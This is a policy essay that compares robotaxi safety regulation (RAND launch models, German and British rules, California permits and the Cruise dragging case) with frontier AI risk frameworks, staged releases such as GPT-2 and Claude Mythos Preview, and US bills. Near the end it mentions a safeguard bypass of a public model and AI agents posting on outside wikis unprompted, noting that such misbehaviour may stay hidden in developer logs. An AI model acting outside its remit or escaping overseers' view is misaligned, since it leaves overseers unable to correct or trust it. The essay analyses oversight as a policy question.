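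Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote that calculation, later worked with David Groves on the opposite problem, which is how many people die while regulators wait. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In simplified form, the number of lives the cars save in a year is

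D × s × r

where D is the number of deaths there would be without them, s is their share of all driving, and r is how much safer they are than human drivers. Kalra and Groves varied how these quantities change over time, which gave 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
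| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | By 2035 | At launch |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The early launch also led to fewer short-run deaths in most scenarios.

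The 10% advantage at launch contributes very little to this result. With the roughly 37,000 US road deaths of 2016, cars that were 10% safer and did 5% of the driving would save 185 lives a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes from the later years, so an early launch helps mainly by bringing those years forward. Kalra and Groves argue that an early launch would do this because cars learn from driving and a larger fleet learns faster. But RAND says that the model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve, and that users supply those assumptions. Waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths if simulation and small fleets could improve the cars just as fast, or if people adopted a proven car more quickly.

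Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry, and thought the right time to deploy was probably when the cars were between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash would cut the lives saved by an early launch from 1.1 million to 200,000. Launching early would still save more lives on average than launching late if the chance of a backlash were below about 58%. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and says that neither he nor the companies influenced the study.

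The choice between 10% and 75% is no longer very relevant for Waymo, because its cars already have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but it still matters for newer companies.

### Who bears the risk that remains

Koopman and Widen argue that having a lower total risk than human drivers is not enough to make automated vehicles acceptably safe, partly because of risk transfer and risk subsidy. Risk transfer moves danger from one group to another, as in the city where more cyclists died. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, the cyclists near it haven't chosen to take the risk. They haven't consented to the risk from human drivers either, so this objection is strongest when their risk rises. A risk subsidy exposes today's road users to more danger so that later ones can have safer cars. The German rule forbids raising overall risk in this way, and RAND's early launch doesn't do so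 because the cars are already safer than the average human driver.

The victims may also be different people. A net saving of 40 lives could mean that the cars prevented 50 deaths and caused 10 through mistakes that no human driver would make. Those ten people would have lived if humans had been driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving called it wrong "without exception" for an automated vehicle to kill someone, but it still allowed licensing, by analogy with airbags. A death from a faulty airbag is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to prevent the death.

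This also helps answer the complaint that a good average can hide negligence. Suppose the company knew about a fault that kills two people a year and could have fixed it cheaply. Its cars would still save 40 lives and satisfy the inequality. But the third rule excuses only unavoidable risks, and another requires manufacturers to keep improving cars they have already delivered. The company would therefore break the German rules even though its cars had a "positive balance of risks".

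Both sides also appeal to drug trials. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who wants cities to adopt driverless cars quickly, for the same reason that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier also quotes a writer with a book on driverless cars, who thinks regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. The writer adds that a drug company can't excuse such deaths by saying that cancer would have killed the patients anyway.

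Several of Schneier's readers objected that what matters is whether more people die with the drug than without it. They are right about total deaths. If 300 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 400 of 1,000 die without it, the 300 deaths are not a reason to stop the trial. But if a contaminated batch killed five of the 300, investigators would have to find the cause even though the drug was saving lives. Drug trials also have volunteers and stopping rules set in advance, while pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test of automated vehicles. The surgeon's argument is strong for injuries, but Waymo's fleet has not driven far enough to show whether it holds for deaths.

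### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires more than a positive balance. Automated cars must make the roads safer overall and be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran until 9 September, proposes ten principles for judging this.

A careful driver is a stricter baseline than an average one. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted people do 10% of the driving and cause 40% of the deaths. Everyone else then has two-thirds of the average death rate. A car that is 10% safer than average would qualify for RAND's early launch, but it would fail the British test because it is still 35% more dangerous than these other drivers.

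The draft judges cars by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards and treat cyclists, and sets no numerical target. The government reasons that Britain has too few automated cars for meaningful crash statistics, and that such statistics come too late for a decision on authorisation. Judging behaviour can also reveal faults that don't show up in an average. Streetsblog reports that a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica in early 2026. This adds only one injury to a crash rate, but an examiner would ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly there.

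The government assumes that if each car behaves carefully, the whole fleet will make roads safer. The San Francisco power cut gives some reason to doubt this, because cautious cars together blocked the streets. The draft also says the cars should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. That would probably rule out a 50% increase in cyclist deaths, but whether it rules out a 5% increase is debatable.

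### The balance for a general-purpose model

The baseline for judging a general-purpose model's harm depends on what its users would have done without it. If they would have done nothing, there is no existing harm for the model to reduce, so any harm it causes counts fully against it.

The people who benefit may also have little in common with those who are harmed. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice saves 100 adults a year, while its role as a companion contributes to 20 suicides among teenagers. The total is positive, but the developer could restrict companionship for teenagers to try to prevent the suicides and still save the 100 adults. A developer should therefore weigh benefits against harms for each use that it can change separately.

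Convenience is harder to weigh against harm. The German licensing rule compares harm only with harm, so it doesn't allow saved time to offset deaths. Otherwise, small savings could outweigh hundreds of deaths. If a chatbot saves 800 million people ten minutes a week, that adds up to about 7 billion hours a year, or the waking hours of nearly 15,000 lifetimes. Societies do trade some safety for convenience, for example when they set speed limits above walking pace. It seems reasonable to let adults accept a small risk to themselves to save time, but much less reasonable to use the time they save to justify a stranger's death.

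The balance is least useful when a model might cause a disaster, for example if it saves 1,000 lives a year in ordinary use but could contribute to a disaster that kills 100 million people.

| Chance of the disaster each year | Expected deaths from it each year | Balance with the 1,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 900 lives saved |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 lives lost |
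| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 lives lost |

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000,000 but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is then 10,090 a year, and more than 99% of them come from the 1 in 1,000 possibility. Experience can't resolve this uncertainty either, because by the rule of three it would take about 300,000 years without a disaster to show that the annual chance is below 1 in 100,000.

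The same arithmetic can also justify almost any release. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing an equally deadly pandemic, that would add 10,000 expected lives saved to the benefits. With a separate limit on the risk of disaster, the decision doesn't depend on which guess is larger. The German rules do something similar by allowing automated driving only if conceivable attacks on the cars could not permanently destroy public confidence in road transport.

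### When the baseline is a rival's model

AI developers more often use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without language models. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how likely an attack would be without help from a language model. The method works less well for loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

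*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model anyone can download adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere. Some companies also compare their models with those of rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found explicit or implicit references to such comparisons in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025.

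| Company and date | Baseline | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival with a dangerous model and no comparable safeguards | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
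| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools and information | "currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as web search | "material 'uplift'" |

Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

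Companies revise these documents often. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta's revision changed its test. Under the 2025 wording, two equally dangerous models could both fall outside the test, because a catastrophe would not depend on either one alone. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat, which both models could do.

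Whether weaker safeguards add risk depends partly on what attackers do. Suppose five companies each face 1,000 misuse attempts a year. Four of them block 99% of attempts and the fifth blocks 60%, so 440 attempts succeed. If the four then weaken their safeguards to block only 61%, the total rises to 1,960. The change would be harmless only if the attackers had already moved to the fifth company, where 2,000 of their 5,000 attempts would have succeeded anyway. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is weakest or can easily switch to it, and add that an attacker may gain from combining two models.

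Accidents don't depend on attackers switching. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault puts its own users at risk too. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing loss of control. A second such model would roughly double the chance, and ten independent ones would bring it to nearly 10%. A company also has to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the safeguards are weak.

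Small steps can add up even if every company judges its rivals correctly. Suppose six companies each release two models a year, and each accepts a risk 5% above that of the latest model on the market. After n releases, the risk of the newest model is

r₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where r₀ is the risk at the start. After one year it is 80% higher, and after three years it is nearly six times as high, although no company ever accepted more than a 5% increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let the overall risk grow in this way without anyone noticing. For models that anyone can download, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier releases a "slippery slope", because a developer can't withdraw such a model if the judgement proves wrong.

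The positive balance required of cars has the opposite effect. A new car has to be safer than what it replaces, so the accepted risk falls if regulators update the baseline as cars improve. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, is unclear on this point. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a company compare its model with downloadable ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft and similar security risks. They find it less clear whether the company may do the same for safeguards against other harms. The code also commits signatories to a safety framework that "goes beyond best practice", as METR (2025) quotes it, which is hard to reconcile with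 following a less careful rival.

A fixed baseline would stop the gradual rise. If the companies agreed never to let risk go more than 50% above its starting level, the ninth release in the example would break the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that fixed standards could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That disadvantage is real, but a regulator could reduce it by applying the same limit to every developer. The regulator would then need to measure the combined risk from all their models.

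## California's robotaxi permits and Claude Mythos: release in stages

A regulator can allow a new system to be released in stages rather than accept all its risk at once. In California, a robotaxi company first tests its cars with a driver on board, then without one, and only then sells rides. Each expansion of access depends on evidence from the previous stage. AI developers also release some models in stages, but they usually decide for themselves when to move to the next stage.

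### Three stages, two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), the DMV's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and those for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018. The DMV proposed a thorough revision in April 2025 and adopted it a year later, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

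The table combines the California DMV's testing rules, in *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, with its rules for public use, which it calls deployment, in *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*. The table covers ordinary cars, and heavy lorries need ten times the mileage.

| Stage | What the company needs first | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests in controlled conditions, a description of its safety case, and cover for $5 million in damages | A trained driver in the seat, and no fares |
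| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, a plan for police and fire crews, and a hotline that answers them within 30 seconds | Approved roads and conditions only, and no fares |
| Deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, and records of collisions, hard braking and stranded cars | The cars must be unable to drive themselves outside the approved conditions |

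The mileage requirement proves very little about crash rates. By the rule of three, a fleet that drove 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a true rate of up to 60 crashes per million miles, about 30 times RAND's figure for human drivers. The requirement screens out cars that fail very often. Beyond that, the DMV relies on the safety case and its own judgement of whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which it does not define numerically.

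A deployment permit has no expiry date. The company must drive another 25,000 test miles and apply again to add an area, a type of road or new hours, drop a weather restriction, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. New software is not on the list of changes that need approval, so an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses would not require a new application, although it changed the cars' behaviour more than an extra hour of service would.

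The CPUC has its own stages. Passengers ride free in its pilot programmes, but companies may charge fares in the deployment programmes that CPUC (2020) created. A company needs a DMV permit first, and for driverless rides it also needs a passenger safety plan. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's revision left the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

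The DMV can suspend a deployment permit on 30 days' notice if, for example, the company breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or submits something misleading. It can suspend it immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information or if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company may ask for a hearing, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime. The 2026 rules also let the DMV take milder measures, such as reducing the fleet, the service area or the operating hours, or requiring a human back in the car.

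### Cruise gets the whole city

In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, which General Motors controlled, to sell driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Six months later Cruise asked to serve the whole city at all hours. City agencies objected. Emergency callers had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months, most of them by Cruise cars. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to expand the service in small steps, keep it out of downtown and peak hours for the time being, and publish data on the cars' readiness before any expansion.

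The CPUC approved the request by three votes to one on 10 August 2023, and also approved a similar one from Waymo, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The CPUC set no limit on fleet size. Cruise was then running 300 cars at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023).

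In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC's decision depended little on the cars' performance. The CPUC's rules set no threshold for past performance, so the commission checked whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable. It left the cars' technical safety to the DMV, which had already approved them for the whole city. It shared the city's concern about blocked streets but called the reports "anecdotes" and promised to collect better data later.

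The city had also calculated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than human drivers. The CPUC correctly replied that 790,000 miles was too short a distance for that comparison. But it also praised Cruise's "good safety record" of five collisions and no injuries under its driverless permit. At RAND's national rate, average human drivers would have had only 0.6 reported injuries in 790,000 miles, so having none over that distance would have been unremarkable. There was too little evidence to show that the cars were either dangerous or safe, and the CPUC's rules favoured expansion in that situation.

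Eight days after the vote, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

### Twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over. It drove another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath. A map error contributed to this movement, which was unnecessary because the car was already in the outermost lane.

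Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's findings in January 2024. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise had planned to play the whole video and rely on it instead of an explanation. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them"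 attitude toward regulators.

A bad connection can't explain Cruise's later statements. On 18 October a Cruise representative discussed the crash with the CPUC and again left out the dragging, according to a filing by CPUC staff. Six days later Cruise announced that it had "proactively" shared the full video with the CPUC, a claim the staff called inaccurate.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage.

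Cruise's fines were small. In June 2024 it agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500, which according to Claims Journal (2024) was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that Cruise settled with the pedestrian for $8 million and that the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation. Later that year Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000.

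Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driving nationwide, recalled its cars and lost its chief executive. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company, but stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### What the permits caught and missed

One crash was enough for the DMV to suspend Cruise, because it exposed a fault in software that the whole fleet shared, and any car might have made the same manoeuvre. The DMV did not have to prove that Cruise had a bad crash rate, which would have taken years. The suspension was quick by the standards of most regulation, but Cruise's cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the crash, including 11 days after the DMV had the full video.

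The stages before the crash did not reveal the fault. Pedestrians seldom end up underneath a car, so neither 50,000 test miles nor a year of night-time service was likely to produce such a case. Smaller steps would have exposed fewer cars to one, but would not have fixed the software. The city had not foreseen this problem either. It had complained about cars that stopped and would not move, and pulling over after a collision partly addresses that complaint, so a regulator who judged Cruise only on blocked streets might have welcomed the manoeuvre.

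Crash data alone would have been nearly useless here, because this crash would appear in a table as a single injury collision caused by another driver. The important fact was what the car did after it stopped, and Cruise had the recording. A regulator with no cameras of its own depends on the company for most of its evidence. Once a company has left out the worst part of one crash, the regulator also has reason to doubt the company's mileage, collision reports and safety case.

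If Cruise had explained the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended its permits, because the manoeuvre itself was dangerous. But Cruise could have taken its cars off the road that day and offered a repair. It did file a recall with new software in November, which addressed the manoeuvre, but by then the DMV also objected to Cruise's failure to explain the dragging.

California has since closed some of the gaps. According to an SFMTA slide, the earlier DMV rules required companies to report crashes during testing but not once they had a deployment permit, so the reporting duty shrank as more people were exposed. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting. They also require records of stranded cars and the mileage data that outsiders need to calculate crash rates. When local emergency officials close off an area, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two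 minutes.

However, the DMV's new definition of a stranded car covers only stops where the car blocks a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. After nearly all of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut, the car drove on by itself, so those stops would not appear in the record, even if they delayed buses.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued a passage of text unusually well for its time. It worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

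The delay gave researchers time to test the effect of each increase in size. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) describes a survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase in size therefore made little difference, which was a sensible reason to go ahead with the release. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this was a weaker reason, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer.

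OpenAI controlled the stages only as long as nobody else could build the same model. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2, built with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI also couldn't undo a release. If the version it released that August had turned out to be harmful, the company could have withheld the next one, but people would have kept their copies.

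### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by user group. In April 2026 it declined to release the model to the public because it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

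Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful, so an outside check was useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

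The difference matters because the programme is supposed to help defenders. Defenders can often find and repair a flaw without a working attack, but attackers need one. Epoch AI's assessment therefore supports the decision to keep the model from the public, but gives less reason to think that early access helped the selected organisations much. It also suggests that other developers would catch up by about November even if they only kept to the old trend.

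By then, few of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger. Still, the first stage showed that people fix software flaws much more slowly than a model can find them, which a laboratory test could not have shown.

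Anthropic did not wait for the repairs before releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview. The release included filters against misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes Fable 5 as in the same class as Mythos Preview. No outside rule specified how many flaws maintainers had to fix before the release, or what else Anthropic had to show during the restricted stage.

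Within three days of the start of the public stage, the Amazon researchers' bypass led the US government to impose export controls. The government acted faster than the DMV had with Cruise, but it had no release permit to suspend, so it used a law meant to control exports.

The restricted stage could hardly have revealed this problem. The organisations Anthropic had chosen were there to defend software and had little reason to attack the company's safeguards, whereas Fable 5 relied on safeguards because its users would be less carefully chosen. Similarly, testing a robotaxi with a driver shows how often the driver has to take over, but not what happens when the car is stranded with nobody in it.

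### How a permit differs from a developer's decision

| | California robotaxis | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows the next stage | DMV and CPUC | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What grows | Area, hours and the right to charge | Size of the published model | From selected organisations to the public |
| How to reverse it | Suspend the permit | Impossible | Switch off access |

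A robotaxi permit for San Francisco confines the car's early mistakes to that city, while a general-purpose model usually reaches people in many countries on its first day. A developer can still limit a model's early mistakes by admitting only some users, withholding tools such as email and payments, or capping how many tasks an agent may run. These limits work only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Anyone can copy published weights and remove the limits, so publishing weights requires stronger evidence of safety than opening a service the developer can close again.

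Even a well-run early stage can miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious harm once in ten million conversations, and its developer first admits 1% of its users, who together have 100,000 conversations a day. The harm has only a 26% chance of occurring in the first 30 days. Once all users are admitted and have ten million conversations a day, it occurs about once a day.

Other harms appear only when many copies of a system are in use. In the invented blackout described earlier, 800 robotaxis overwhelmed the remote staff, but a trial with 100 cars and the same staff would have had no queue. Similarly, a model can help one person write a better complaint to a council, but if a million people use it this way, the council may receive more letters than it can handle. A staged release can catch such effects only if, even after a successful pilot, the developer keeps measuring and widens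 access gradually until the release is complete.

Outsiders are also less likely to catch an AI developer that leaves something out. The Cruise crash happened on a city street, and a second agency knew enough to tell the DMV. An AI agent's misbehaviour may exist only in logs that its developer holds. OpenAI disclosed its agents' posts on outside wikis after researchers had found them, but the researchers couldn't have found misbehaviour that stayed on the company's computers.

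### The proposals before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would therefore share two features of California's permits, an outside authority and the power to stop a release, but their other provisions differ.

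| Proposal | Status | Main difference | Counterpart in California's car rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The CPUC's approvals without a performance threshold |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The DMV's permit |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Partly the required cover for damages; the DMV has no inspectors inside car companies |

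The MONITOR Act comes closest to a car permit. Approval before release matters most for published weights, because blocking a model does little once people have downloaded it. The Act would have moved the government's decision on Fable 5 from three days after the launch to before it. It is less certain that this would have helped, because the US government had helped test the model before the launch and had not found the bypass.

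The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address companies' lack of candour. An evaluator inside Cruise could have seen the whole video on the morning after the crash, whatever the company said in its meetings. An evaluator inside an AI company could read the logs of a failed test before the company published a report. Evaluators would need the right to tell the regulator what they had seen, and enough technical knowledge to recognise an omission. Limits on capability growth could also create real stages by keeping a developer at one level until it had shown that its safeguards worked there.

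The FRONTIER Act would leave the regulator more discretion. This could be sensible while nobody knows which measurements predict harm, and the DMV also works without a numerical standard. But the CPUC's decision on Cruise shows that an agency with no threshold may approve an expansion because the application is complete, even when the evidence can't establish whether the system is safe.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could still go further, as California did with cars. Timing is a particular problem for the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once. By comparison, Anthropic went from a restricted model to a public one of the same class in about two months.
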